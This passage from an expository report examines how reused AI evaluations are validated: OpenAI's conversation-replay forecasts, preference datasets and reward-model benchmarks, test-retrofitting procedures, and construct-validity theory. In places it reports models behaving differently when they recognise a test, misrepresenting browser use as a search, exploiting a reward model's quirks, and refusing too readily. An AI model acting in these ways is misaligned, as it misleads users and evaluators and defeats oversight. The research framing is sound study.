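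OpenAI calls the newer method deployment simulation. It removes identifying information from recent traffic, picks conversations at random, and cuts each one off after a user message. The new model writes the next reply, and another model grades that reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing banned sexual content or deceiving the user about a tool. OpenAI uses the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release, and later checks the forecast against real traffic. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

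Tests built from real conversations are more realistic and harder for a model to recognise. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with users. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records came from real use or from an evaluation. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations. For conventional tests, including the AIME and SWE-bench, the figure was at least 98.9%. GPT-5.2 reasoned about how people were overseeing it in 0.08% of replayed conversations, compared with 62% to 76% of cases in two groups of alignment tests.

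The forecasts were useful but imprecise, with most falling within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When a type of banned content became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for Challenging Prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, replay did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The worst forecast was for replies in which the model used the web browser as a calculator but presented this as a search. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2.

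### What a replayed conversation cannot show

In a replay of a logged conversation, another model wrote the earlier replies. The new model might have asked a different question at the start or refused a request, and the user would then have written something else. The test also ends with the new model's reply, so nobody sees how the user would respond.

Williams and colleagues estimated the size of this problem by having GPT-5.4 continue some conversations begun with GPT-5.2 and others begun with GPT-5.4 itself. The rates of misbehaviour differed between the two sets by a factor of about 2.5 at most. The largest forecasting errors, including the one for the browser habit, came mainly from differences between the test set-up and the real service. These results apply to successive versions of similar models. A new model with very different abilities would attract different requests, which old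 conversations would represent poorly.

Replay is even harder when a model uses tools, because a coding assistant's next step depends on files and services that may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an untested model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses. When the imitating model had access to the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time and records of earlier tool use, a model asked to tell the real record from the imitation was right only about half the time.

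Challenging Prompts have a different weakness because they were chosen from cases where earlier models failed. Suppose two models each misbehave on 1% of prompts, but on different ones. On a test built from the first model's failures, the first would score terribly and the second almost perfectly, although they are equally safe. OpenAI's prompts came from several models' failures, so the effect is probably weaker, but it still tends to favor a new model over the earlier ones.

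This selection also brings back the selective-labels problem, because a harmful reply can become a test case only if a user, a filter or a reviewer noticed it. Random replay doesn't require anyone to have noticed the harm before, but the model that grades the replies still has to recognise it. To detect deception, the grader often relies on the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and future models may reveal less of that reasoning.

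OpenAI's sample leaves out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with file attachments and users who don't allow their data to improve its models. People who intend to misuse a model may well prefer temporary chats, so the sample could understate deliberate misuse.

Researchers outside OpenAI can't use its logs, so Williams and colleagues also tried replay with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time. An outside auditor could therefore learn something from WildChat, but little about small differences.

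Any random sample can miss very rare harms. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has less than a 10% chance of including one. Evaluators can instead include more of the conversations that look risky and correct for this afterwards, as Williams and colleagues suggest for future work. Suppose risky conversations make up 1% of traffic but half of the test, and the model fails in 10% of them and in 0.1% of the rest. The failure rate in the test is about 5%, but weighting each group by its share of real traffic gives 0.2%. Evaluators can make this correction only if they know how likely each conversation was to enter the test, and a log of flagged posts doesn't record that.

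## What does agreement with a preference dataset show?

The people who label a preference dataset compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one, whereas a moderator judges one item against a written rule. Developers train reward models on these choices, and evaluators reuse some of them as a test.

A reward model learns from many thousands of comparisons, so it can pick up a general tendency even if many of the choices are careless. A test built from the same dataset treats each choice, careless or not, as the correct answer to a question.

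### How Anthropic collected its comparisons

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a dataset, now known as HH-RLHF, that many researchers have reused. Crowd workers chatted with Anthropic's language models and, at each turn, chose between two possible replies. The conversation continued from the reply they chose.

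On the helpfulness task, workers asked for advice or help with any text-based job, and chose the more helpful and honest reply. On the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the *more* harmful reply. The researchers collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. In the instructions, though, they warned that the model often invents facts, statistics and web links, and told workers not to reward it for saying anything false. One example was a reply in which the AI claimed to have a son who knew all about introducing cats to dogs. If two replies were about equally good, workers could click a button near the middle of the scale. The researchers dropped the weakest preferences and gave the others equal weight, so the data doesn't distinguish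 slight preferences from strong ones.

The workers were chosen for the quality of their writing, and their choices were not checked for agreement with anyone else's. At one stage, about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data.

### From choices to scores

To turn choices into scores, developers usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each response a reward *r* and predicts how often people will prefer response A to response B:

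P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*_B − *r*_A))

The probability is 50% if the two rewards are equal, 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and 88% if it is higher by 2. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that the formula comes from assuming that a person perceives each response's reward with some random error, and that these errors follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution.

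Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible under this formula. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change the probabilities, and a score of 3 has no meaning by itself.

Evaluators who use a preference dataset as a test usually report accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher reward. Accuracy doesn't measure how much higher that reward is, though the size of the difference matters for training.

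### Why noise does more harm in a test

Suppose people would prefer A to B 90% of the time, but 30% of the labels are flipped at random. A then wins 66% of the comparisons (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3). The preference looks weaker, but A still wins most of the comparisons, so a reward model trained on enough similar pairs can learn that people prefer A.

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped 30% of the training labels in four preference datasets and trained reward models on them from four base models. In 14 of the 16 combinations, the reward model kept at least 88% of its best accuracy. The worst result, 79%, was on HH-RLHF. They call the datasets extremely robust to noise, which slightly overstates the result because guessing already scores 50%. For example, a model that falls from 70% to 62% keeps 89% of its accuracy but loses two fifths of its advantage over guessing.

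More data can make up for random errors in training, but not in a test. Let *a* be a model's true accuracy and *e* the share of test labels that are wrong. The model gets credit when both it and the label are right, and also when both are wrong:

measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

With a quarter of the labels wrong, the results look like this:

| True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|
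| 100% | 75% |
| 90% | 70% |
| 80% | 65% |
| 50% | 50% |

If a quarter of the preference labels are wrong at random, a perfect model agrees with only 75% of them, and a real difference of 10 points between two models shrinks to 5. Collecting more pairs makes the 75% estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 100%.

An error rate of 25% is realistic for HH-RLHF. When Anthropic's researchers labelled about 320 of the pairs, they agreed with the crowd workers on about 63%. If both groups made mistakes independently and equally often, each had an error rate of about 25%, since 0.75² + 0.25² is 0.625. If the researchers were always right, the workers were wrong 37% of the time. Under these assumptions, a flawless model would agree with the workers' labels on between 63% and 75% of pairs. Bai and colleagues suspect that this sample was unusually hard, so the true figure may be higher.

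Other datasets have slightly higher agreement. Shen and colleagues cite 76% for a dataset of summaries and 73% for one of general instructions. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) puts the usual limit at 70% to 80%.

Some of this disagreement comes from different preferences rather than error. One person may want a short answer and another a detailed one, so they will choose different responses however carefully they judge. The formula counts the minority view as an error whether or not it is one.

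It also assumes that the model's mistakes are independent of the mistakes in the labels. This is often false, because developers usually train a reward model on one part of a dataset and test it on the rest. If the workers tend to prefer confident answers, the reward model learns to rate those answers higher, which raises its test score. A score above the ceiling may therefore mean that a model has learned the workers' biases. Bai and colleagues' reward model agreed with the workers more often than the researchers did.

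The score also depends on which pairs are chosen. Their final reward model was 74% accurate on replies from the earliest chatbot, 70% on replies that an earlier reward model had already selected as good, and 67% on replies from the latest chatbots. Accuracy fell because the later replies were better, which made them harder to tell apart.

### Cleaning the labels

Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, tried to make HH-RLHF a more reliable test. They asked GPT-4 to compare the two responses in each pair four times. They kept a pair only if GPT-4 gave the same verdict at least three times, whether or not that verdict matched the original label. They also removed pairs with a toxic chosen response, an empty response, or two identical responses.

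Removing empty and identical responses clearly improves the test, but the new labels may not be a better record of human preference. GPT-4 can make the same mistake four times in a row, and people may have a clear preference on a pair that is difficult for GPT-4. The cleaned test partly measures agreement with GPT-4.

Even so, it revealed some very weak reward models. The best of those tested, Starling-34B, scored 80.2% on the mixed test set, while one based on GPT-J scored 66.5%. Beaver-7B chose the right response in only 25.4% of the basic helpfulness pairs, where guessing would be right about 50% of the time. Liu and colleagues also compared reward scores with human ratings of a chatbot's responses. The GPT-J model's scores matched the ratings poorly, which casts doubt on studies that used it to decide which chatbot was better.

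### What one choice can combine

A preference label doesn't record why the reader chose a response. The reader may have chosen it because it is correct, because it is longer and looks more thorough, or because it has a friendlier tone.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested how well reward models tell correct answers from incorrect ones, and included a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel that favours longer answers. The baseline was right 46% of the time on average and 31% on programming problems. A reward model that learned from its data to favour length would therefore choose incorrect code more often than correct code.

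A reward model can score well on the harmlessness task by learning to recognise risky requests and favour any refusal, because "I can't answer that" is nearly always less harmful than the alternative. Some of Anthropic's early chatbots, trained with such rewards, told users to seek therapy whenever they expressed any displeasure. Workers had picked the more harmful reply at each turn, so the data contained few examples of a thoughtful answer to a harmful request, such as one that explains what is wrong with the request or tries to talk the person out of it.

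Helpfulness and harmlessness can also conflict. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other, although larger models trained on both learned to handle both. Zhou and colleagues ranked their ten best reward models separately on the two qualities, and the rankings had a correlation of −0.57. A single accuracy figure for a mixed dataset doesn't show how a model does on each quality, and changing the mixture could change which model ranks first.

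People often can't tell whether a response is true. Despite warnings, Anthropic's workers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work, even though links are among the easiest things to check. The researchers had not expected the workers to check many facts.

Preference labels also depend on who gave them. Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, trained a separate reward model on each of several preference datasets and tested it on the others. They found that training on one dataset could reduce accuracy on another. Like moderators' labels of harm, preference labels reflect the judgments of particular people following particular instructions, and 20 prolific crowd workers are too small a group to represent people in general.

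### Does a more accurate reward model produce a better chatbot?

An imperfect test could still be useful if it showed which reward model to train with. Developers use reward models in two main ways. In best-of-*N* sampling, a chatbot writes several responses and the user gets the one with the highest reward, while the chatbot stays the same. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot receives a reward for each response and gradually changes so that high-reward responses become more likely.

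*RewardBench* (2024) was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. It presents a prompt with a better and a worse response, in areas including chat, reasoning and safety. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) later noted that it was still an open question whether accuracy on a fixed preference dataset predicts how well a reward model works in training.

Zhou and colleagues built RMB to reflect actual use more closely. They took prompts from real users, had 14 language models respond, and had GPT-4 score the responses. On a sample of pairs, human annotators agreed with GPT-4 75% of the time for helpfulness and 78% for harmlessness. RMB includes ordinary pairs and also lists in which a reward model must rank one good response above every worse one.

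The RMB paper checks its benchmark by using reward models to pick the best of five responses and scoring the picks on other benchmarks. Reward models that did well on RMB tended to pick better responses, and RMB's lists of responses generally predicted this better than its pairs did. RewardBench predicted it poorly. The paper does not test the reward models in reinforcement learning, which it describes as too slow and unstable for this purpose.

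In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested both uses. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unpublished requests from real users. For most prompts, a reward model has to find the one good response among four, so guessing scores 25%. They judged responses mainly by whether they were correct or followed instructions, because they considered human preferences too subjective a target.

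For best-of-*N*, 113 reward models each chose among 16 responses to questions in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and other areas. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its choices was 0.87. The reward models ranged from poor to excellent, which makes a high correlation easier to get, but the result is still good evidence that the benchmark works for this use.

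For reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the same chatbot, Tulu 3 8B SFT, separately with each of 17 reward models. Before this training, the chatbot averaged 54.1 on a set of tasks. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results. But reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark produced similarly good chatbots, at about the level of a comparison model that averaged 60.3.

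Some of the highest-scoring reward models did not improve the chatbot. They had been built from a different model than the chatbot, such as Llama's instruction-tuned version, or trained on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with other benchmarks. They advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to a model from their own chatbot's family.

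A smaller experiment by Liu and colleagues seems to support accuracy more. They trained a chatbot with each of four reward models, and on the mixed test set, more accurate reward models gave better results. But the least accurate one was right only 46% of the time, so this partly repeats the finding that bad reward models give bad results. They also measured the outcome with a reward score. On the basic helpfulness prompts, the second most accurate reward model did best.

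### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) offers an explanation for the weak link between a reward model's accuracy and the results of reinforcement learning. Suppose a chatbot tends to write one of two responses to a prompt, and the first is better. One reward model scores them 0.9 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.50. Both rank the pair correctly, so both are 100% accurate. But reinforcement learning makes a response more likely according to how far its reward is above average. The second reward model's scores are both very close to their average, so they give the chatbot almost nothing to learn from.

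Training is provably slow when the rewards that a reward model gives to the chatbot's own responses have low variance, however accurate the reward model is. The minimum time the chatbot needs to improve by a given amount grows in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the minimum ten times longer.

Multiplying every reward by the same number may not solve the problem. A reward model's scores may differ mostly between responses that the chatbot would hardly ever write, and be nearly equal for the ones it does write. The variance therefore depends on the chatbot too, and a reward model that works well for training one chatbot may work badly for another.

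In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a chatbot based on Pythia-2.8B. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of true human preference so that they could measure every result exactly. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the chatbot's own responses and responses from a public dataset, UltraFeedback. They also built a sixth that ranked all responses perfectly but gave them rewards that were close together. All the rewards were on the same overall scale. The table shows four of the six models.

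| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the chatbot's responses | Accuracy on the public dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the chatbot's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the public dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfect ranker improved the chatbot much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. Across the six reward models, variance correlated at 0.83 with the chatbot's improvement after one pass through the training prompts, while accuracy on the public dataset correlated at −0.51. The average of variance and accuracy correlated most strongly with improvement, at 0.94.

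The negative correlation comes from six reward models, one of which was designed to be accurate and slow, so it shouldn't be taken as a general rule. Razin and colleagues say that the relationship changes with the choice of reward models. Accuracy also matters more as training goes on, because continued training on an inaccurate reward eventually makes a chatbot worse by the true standard.

The third row of the table is more worrying for anyone who reuses a preference dataset as a test. Of the five ordinary reward models, the one trained only on the public dataset scored highest on that dataset and lowest on the chatbot's own responses. A developer who chose a reward model by its score on the public dataset would have picked this one, even though training with reward models of this kind gave poor results in the experiments.

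Best-of-*N* doesn't have the variance problem because it simply picks the response with the highest score. Scores of 0.51 and 0.50 lead to the same choice as 0.9 and 0.1, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best one to use. This fits Malik and colleagues' results, where benchmark scores predicted performance well for best-of-*N* but poorly for reinforcement learning.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that accuracy and similar measures count any departure from the true reward as harmful, although different errors affect training in different ways. For instance, a ranking error about a response that the chatbot never writes will hardly affect its training, but lowers accuracy as much as any other. Zeng, Dai and colleagues propose also checking calibration, which is whether a reward model is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. In their experiments, better-calibrated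 reward models tended to produce better-aligned chatbots.

### Votes from Chatbot Arena

On the website Chatbot Arena, members of the public type a prompt, read responses from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the one they prefer. The site ranks the chatbots by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the votes, with one score for each chatbot instead of one for each response. Researchers have since used the votes to train reward models, and to test both reward models and language models that act as judges.

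Frick and colleagues built such a test from 16,038 votes by 6,120 people on 20 chatbots. Their best judge, a combination of several language models, agreed with 68.6% of the individual votes. But a ranking of the 20 chatbots based on its verdicts had a correlation of 0.97 with the ranking based on users' votes. Single votes are noisy, and averaging removes much of the noise. The votes are therefore much better suited to ranking chatbots, their original purpose, than to serving as the correct answer for each comparison.

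They then ran one of the few experiments in which people judged the language models trained using reward models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models scored them. For each reward model, the researchers trained a copy of Llama to prefer the responses that the reward model had scored highest, using direct preference optimization, a method that learns from pairs of responses without a reinforcement-learning loop. In September 2024 they put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena and collected 12,190 votes on these and three unmodified Llama models.

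The original model scored 1178 and the best copy scored 1216. On the usual scale for such scores, that difference means users would prefer the copy about 55% of the time. Four of the nine copies scored slightly lower than the original, though within the margin of error. One of these four had learned from the experiment's largest reward model, which had 340 billion parameters.

Accuracy on individual votes predicted these results better than any other kind of measure, with a correlation of 0.77 for the best version. A reward model's ability to rank the 20 chatbots had almost no relation to the results. Training depends on judgements about single responses, so errors that cancel out in a ranking still matter. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the results.

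These correlations are uncertain. With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers had tried many measures to find the best one. They had also picked reward models that did well on RewardBench, which limits what RewardBench scores can predict, just as bar exam scores predict little among people who all passed. The test votes, most of the training prompts and the final votes all came from the same website, so part of the correlation may reflect its users' preferences, which other people might not share.

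If the site is used as a public ranking, developers can also inflate their scores by choosing which results to publish. The scores in this experiment had a margin of error of about 10 points either way. If a developer tested ten equally good versions of a chatbot and published only the highest score, that score would be about 8 points too high on average, by chance.

### When preference is the right criterion

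Sometimes an evaluator wants to know which model people will choose. A hospital comparing two assistants might ask which one its doctors prefer for writing up notes. Ordinary benchmarks weren't designed to answer that, and Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) tried to adapt them in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*.

Their method gives each benchmark question a weight. It starts with a set of models, their answers to every question, and a ranking of the models by preference. It then adjusts the weights so that the models' weighted scores match that ranking as closely as possible. Questions that preferred models tend to get right receive more weight, and questions unrelated to preference receive little. The researchers can then use the weights to score a new model without collecting more preferences.

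The study used 21,065 questions from five benchmarks and tested the weights on models larger than those used to learn them. For models with at least 70 billion parameters, the unweighted benchmarks correctly predicted which of two models was more helpful 54.2% of the time, and the weighted ones 77.8%. Using only the single task that best matched the preferences, a simpler method, gave 67.5%. With helpfulness preferences from a different source, the weights and the single task were both right about 62% of the time.

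Reward models, not people, supplied these preferences by scoring each model's responses to IFEval, a benchmark for following precise instructions. This is an especially weak basis for assessing honesty, the study's other target. The results show that the weights can reproduce a reward model's ranking, but it is not yet known whether they would reproduce a ranking by doctors or other users.

The method also needed about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions to work well, and few hospitals could collect preferences about that many models. Twenty models would have been enough if the researchers had known in advance which ones to pick.

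### What preferences can say about alignment

Users' votes are direct evidence of which chatbot's responses they prefer. The votes are less direct evidence of honesty or harmlessness, because users may not know whether a response is honest or harmless, or may not care.

Honesty is hard to judge from a preference when the reader doesn't know the answer. Bai and colleagues tested their reward model on a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It was right 86% of the time, compared with an average of 75% for people. Its three most confident mistakes were all about honesty. In the worst, the question was how US presidential elections work, and the reward model scored a fluent explanation with the wrong number of electors much higher than an admission of not knowing. Anthropic's researchers had written these responses themselves, so they were unlike the chatbot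 replies the reward model had learned from. However, a chatbot in training may also start to produce unfamiliar responses.

Bai and colleagues also split their data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used only the first model to train a chatbot. At first, the chatbot's scores from both models rose similarly. After about 150,000 training samples, the first model kept giving higher scores than the second, because the chatbot had begun to exploit the first model's quirks. Measuring accuracy on a fixed set of older responses can't reveal this. The second model could reveal only part of it, because both models had learned from the same workers' preferences and could make the same errors.

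Harmlessness is also hard to measure from users' preferences because the harm may fall on someone else. A person who wants help planning a bank robbery will prefer the chatbot that helps. In Chatbot Arena, the person who typed the prompt votes on the replies, and Frick and colleagues used an automatic filter to remove potentially harmful conversations from their test, so a high score on that test is little evidence of harmlessness. Anthropic's harmlessness data avoid this problem because workers deliberately labelled harm. A reward model that agrees with their labels can identify the worse of two replies, but it may never have been trained on a good one.

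## How should the validity of a reused evaluation be argued?

Under the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a test's developer has to supply evidence for the uses it recommends. Anyone who interprets the scores in a way that nobody has validated has to justify that interpretation, with new evidence if necessary. Anthropic collected its preference pairs to train reward models, so whoever uses them to measure a chatbot's values, rather than Anthropic, has to show that they measure those values.

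Different people often reuse the same artifact in turn, and anyone who makes a new claim from it has to support that claim. Django's developers don't have to show that their tests can grade a model. SWE-bench uses those tests to grade models, so it has to show that passing them means resolving the issue. A company that then cites SWE-bench scores as a reason to hire fewer engineers needs evidence about engineering work, which SWE-bench never claimed to provide.

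The *Standards* allow evidence from past studies to carry over when the studies are numerous, cover similar situations, and agree once researchers have corrected for statistical distortions. AI evaluation seldom meets these conditions, because each new model is a new kind of test-taker. Even a test suite's error rate changes with the model, since weaker models have a larger share of passing patches that are wrong.

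### Procedures for repurposing a test

Wendler and Powers work for the Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American test developer. McLeod (2021), in *Investigating Test Purpose Pluralism and Test Retrofitting in High-Stakes Language Proficiency Testing*, summarises their procedure in four steps:

1. Compare the original use with the new one, and work out which evidence is missing.
2. Give good reasons to expect that the new group will approach the questions much as the original group did.
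3. Build a validity argument from the evidence available soon, and plan how to collect the rest.
4. Deal promptly with any problem that threatens the argument.

Step 2 is the hardest to satisfy with a language model. Strong models can answer 40% to 50% of medical questions correctly from the answer options alone, and examiners don't expect candidates to work that way. A benchmark builder then has to show that this difference between models and candidates doesn't matter for the claim, or make a narrower claim.

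*Test architecture, test retrofit* (Fulcher and Davidson, 2009) compares tests with buildings, which people also alter and put to new uses. An "upgrade retrofit" makes a test better at its original job, while a "change retrofit" gives it a new purpose or new test-takers. In the paper's eleven-step procedure, a panel of experts decides whether to go ahead before planning any changes. To decide, the panel considers whether a new test would be better, looks at other tests for the same purpose, and consults the people affected. McLeod notes that Wendler and Powers' procedure has no such decision point. AI evaluation would benefit from one, because someone who has already collected thousands of exam questions has little incentive to ask whether they suit the new purpose.

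The two pairs of researchers also disagree about whether repurposing tests is a good idea. Wendler and Powers think it wasteful to ignore the work put into an existing test, especially as customers want good tests quickly. Fulcher and Davidson had called the practice "sleight of hand" in 2007 and saw it as a way for testing companies to get more business. They wrote that a missing validity argument "should alert score users to the likelihood of invalidity and test misuse".

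ETS sells tests, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Both require an explicit argument for the new use. They differ mainly on whether the new use can begin while some of the evidence is still missing. Starting early seems reasonable for a researcher comparing two training methods, who can correct a mistake later, but it is much harder to defend when the score decides whether a company may release a dangerous model.

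According to McLeod, the International English Language Testing System (IELTS) was meant for admission to academic study, but by the mid-1990s governments were using it for immigration applications. A university wants to know whether an applicant can follow lectures and write essays, but an electrician may do badly at academic writing and still speak English well enough to work safely. A wrong decision can keep that person out of the country. Fulcher and Davidson found no documented example of a change retrofit in language testing, and McLeod's later search found no study that had used their procedure.

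Sometimes the existing items can't support the new use, whatever the argument. McLeod describes Jang's attempt to use an ETS reading test to diagnose each student's weaknesses. Jang listened to 11 students think aloud as they answered and analysed the results of more than 2,000 test-takers. Jang identified nine reading skills, but the questions covered them unevenly and the skills could not be separated from one another. Jang concluded that a diagnostic test needs its own design. Anyone who uses a general benchmark to diagnose a model's specific weaknesses may have the same problem.

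### Kane's chain of inferences

The measurement theorist Michael Kane proposed writing out a validity argument as a chain from what the test-taker did to the resulting decision. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments* defines the chain's four links, and *Validation of educational assessments* gives examples of the evidence for them.

| Link | Inference | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | From a performance to a score | Checks on the wording of items and the scoring rules; training of raters |
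| Generalisation | From the score to the expected score on similar tasks | How many tasks there are and how the builder sampled them; agreement between items and between raters |
| Extrapolation | From the expected score to real work | Realistic conditions; comparison with performance at work |
| Implications | From real work to a decision | What happens when people act on the score |

Each link in the argument starts from the conclusion of the one before, so strong evidence for one link can't make up for a failure at another. If the answer key is faulty, a benchmark with 10,000 tasks gives a precise estimate of the wrong thing. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments* recommends testing the most questionable assumptions first. With a reused artifact, these usually concern a safeguard from the original setting that no longer exists.

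Reused software tests lack the safeguard of a maintainer who reads the code. Scoring is the step in the validity argument that fails most often, because the tests reject some correct patches and accept some wrong ones. But extrapolation can cause a larger error, because maintainers also reject code that works.

Professional exams usually score models correctly, since each answer is a single letter and the answer key is mostly right. The extrapolation from exam score to professional competence fails, because licensing bodies also rely on other checks, none of which a model has been through.

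The validity argument for a reused moderation log fails at scoring if the evaluator counts every unlabelled post as safe. Dropping the unlabelled posts avoids this but creates a problem at generalisation, because only posts that somebody flagged remain. A model that judges those well may still do badly on ordinary posts.

Preference datasets have many doubtful labels, which is a scoring problem. If the errors are random, they lower every reward model's accuracy but mostly preserve the ranking. Extrapolation is a more serious problem when a developer uses accuracy on old response pairs to choose a reward model for training a new chatbot, because that accuracy may not carry over to the new chatbot's responses.

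### Three accounts of validity

Kane's chain is more useful for showing how to support a claim than for defining the words in it, such as "reasoning". In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) compares three accounts of how a score relates to a construct. Someone using the AIME to measure mathematical reasoning would have to meet different requirements under each account.

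Cronbach and Meehl argue that a construct gets its meaning from its expected relations to other constructs and to observations, which they call a nomological network. To use the AIME as a test of mathematical reasoning, an evaluator would first list the tasks that make up mathematical reasoning, the abilities that should be related to it, and those that should not. The AIME would have to cover those tasks, alone or together with other tests. Its scores should then correlate with scores on tests of the related abilities (convergent evidence) but not with scores on tests of the unrelated ones (discriminant evidence).

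In the inferential account, which comes from Messick and Kane, the evaluator states what the AIME score is supposed to show and how it will be used, then supports each step of that inference. The argument doesn't depend on whether mathematical reasoning really exists inside the model.

It does matter for the psychologist Denny Borsboom, who holds that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. The evaluator would have to find something in the model that corresponds to mathematical reasoning and show that changing it changes the AIME score. Researchers have traced how models perform narrow tasks, such as adding numbers or recalling where a landmark is, but Freiesleben finds no convincing result of this kind for broad abilities such as reasoning.

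Freiesleben prefers the network account, arguing that Borsboom's standard is too demanding for now and that people can usefully describe and predict a model's behaviour in terms of abilities without settling what exists inside it. Freiesleben also objects that the inferential account says too little about what the test measures and mixes measurement with the ethics and consequences of using the score.

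The complaint about breadth is old, and Shepard (2016) replies that Kane's approach addresses it because writing out the argument helps evaluators set priorities. The other complaint is stronger, but Kane had already accepted that claims about theoretical constructs usually need a network to support them. Freiesleben acknowledges this and expects the network account to need ideas from the inferential account when people consider the legal and ethical uses of scores. The choice between the two accounts is therefore less stark than the paper's title implies.

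Networks also have problems when the benchmark already exists. Freiesleben recommends designing the network before the test, but someone who reuses the AIME already has the questions and may be tempted to define mathematical reasoning as whatever those questions cover.

It is also unclear which network to use. Freiesleben suggests starting with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which groups narrow tasks into broad abilities, such as reasoning and memory, and relates those abilities to a general factor. This keeps words like "reasoning" close to their everyday meaning. If a model's scores conflict with the theory, Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first.

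That advice could easily mislead. People who are good at advanced mathematics tend to be competent at arithmetic, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on the AIME and badly at multiplication. A multiplication test measures multiplication about as directly as a test can, so the mistake is more likely to lie in expecting the human pattern in a model than in the test. Freiesleben does allow that a network for models may turn out to differ from the human one.

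### What patterns across models can show

Checking a network also requires meaningful correlations, but differences in model size can inflate them. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed results from a public leaderboard of open models on 19 sets of problems from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. The average correlation between two sets was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that the number of parameters could predict.

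A standard factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying abilities that could explain the scores, produced one dominant factor. This factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the problem sets shared, and model size explained about 47% of the differences in it. Two benchmarks can therefore correlate strongly mainly because large models do well on both. An evaluator who treats such a correlation as convergent evidence may be mistaking the effect of model size for a shared ability.

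Kearns proposes a "structured capabilities model" to separate the two. In it, size affects abilities, and abilities affect scores along an S-shaped curve that levels off near 0% and 100%. The dominant factor disappears, and the three largest factors account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. But a version with the S-shaped curve and no role for size gives 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve seems to have removed the dominant factor. The three largest factors still correlate with size.

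Kearns also tested whether the new model predicts scores on a problem set that was not used to fit it. Its average error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method. Kearns presents this as an improvement, but the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it comes from one of the 19 sets. For now, factor models are better at showing that several benchmarks overlap than at establishing what any of them measures.

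Item response theory works with single questions instead of whole benchmarks. Testing companies use it for exams such as the Graduate Record Examination. In a common version, the chance that a test-taker passes an item is:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

- *θ* (theta) is the test-taker's ability.
- *b* is the item's difficulty, the ability at which the chance of passing is 50%.
- *a* is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones.

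With *a* = 2, someone whose ability is one unit above the item's difficulty passes 88% of the time, and someone whose ability is one unit below it passes 12% of the time. With *a* = 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%, so a result on the item is much weaker evidence of ability. The curve has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, with the item in place of the rival response.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied this to 192 models' answers to more than 5,000 items from eight safety benchmarks. The models' abilities on the eight benchmarks formed three groups, which the paper calls refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Together these explained 77% of the variation between models.

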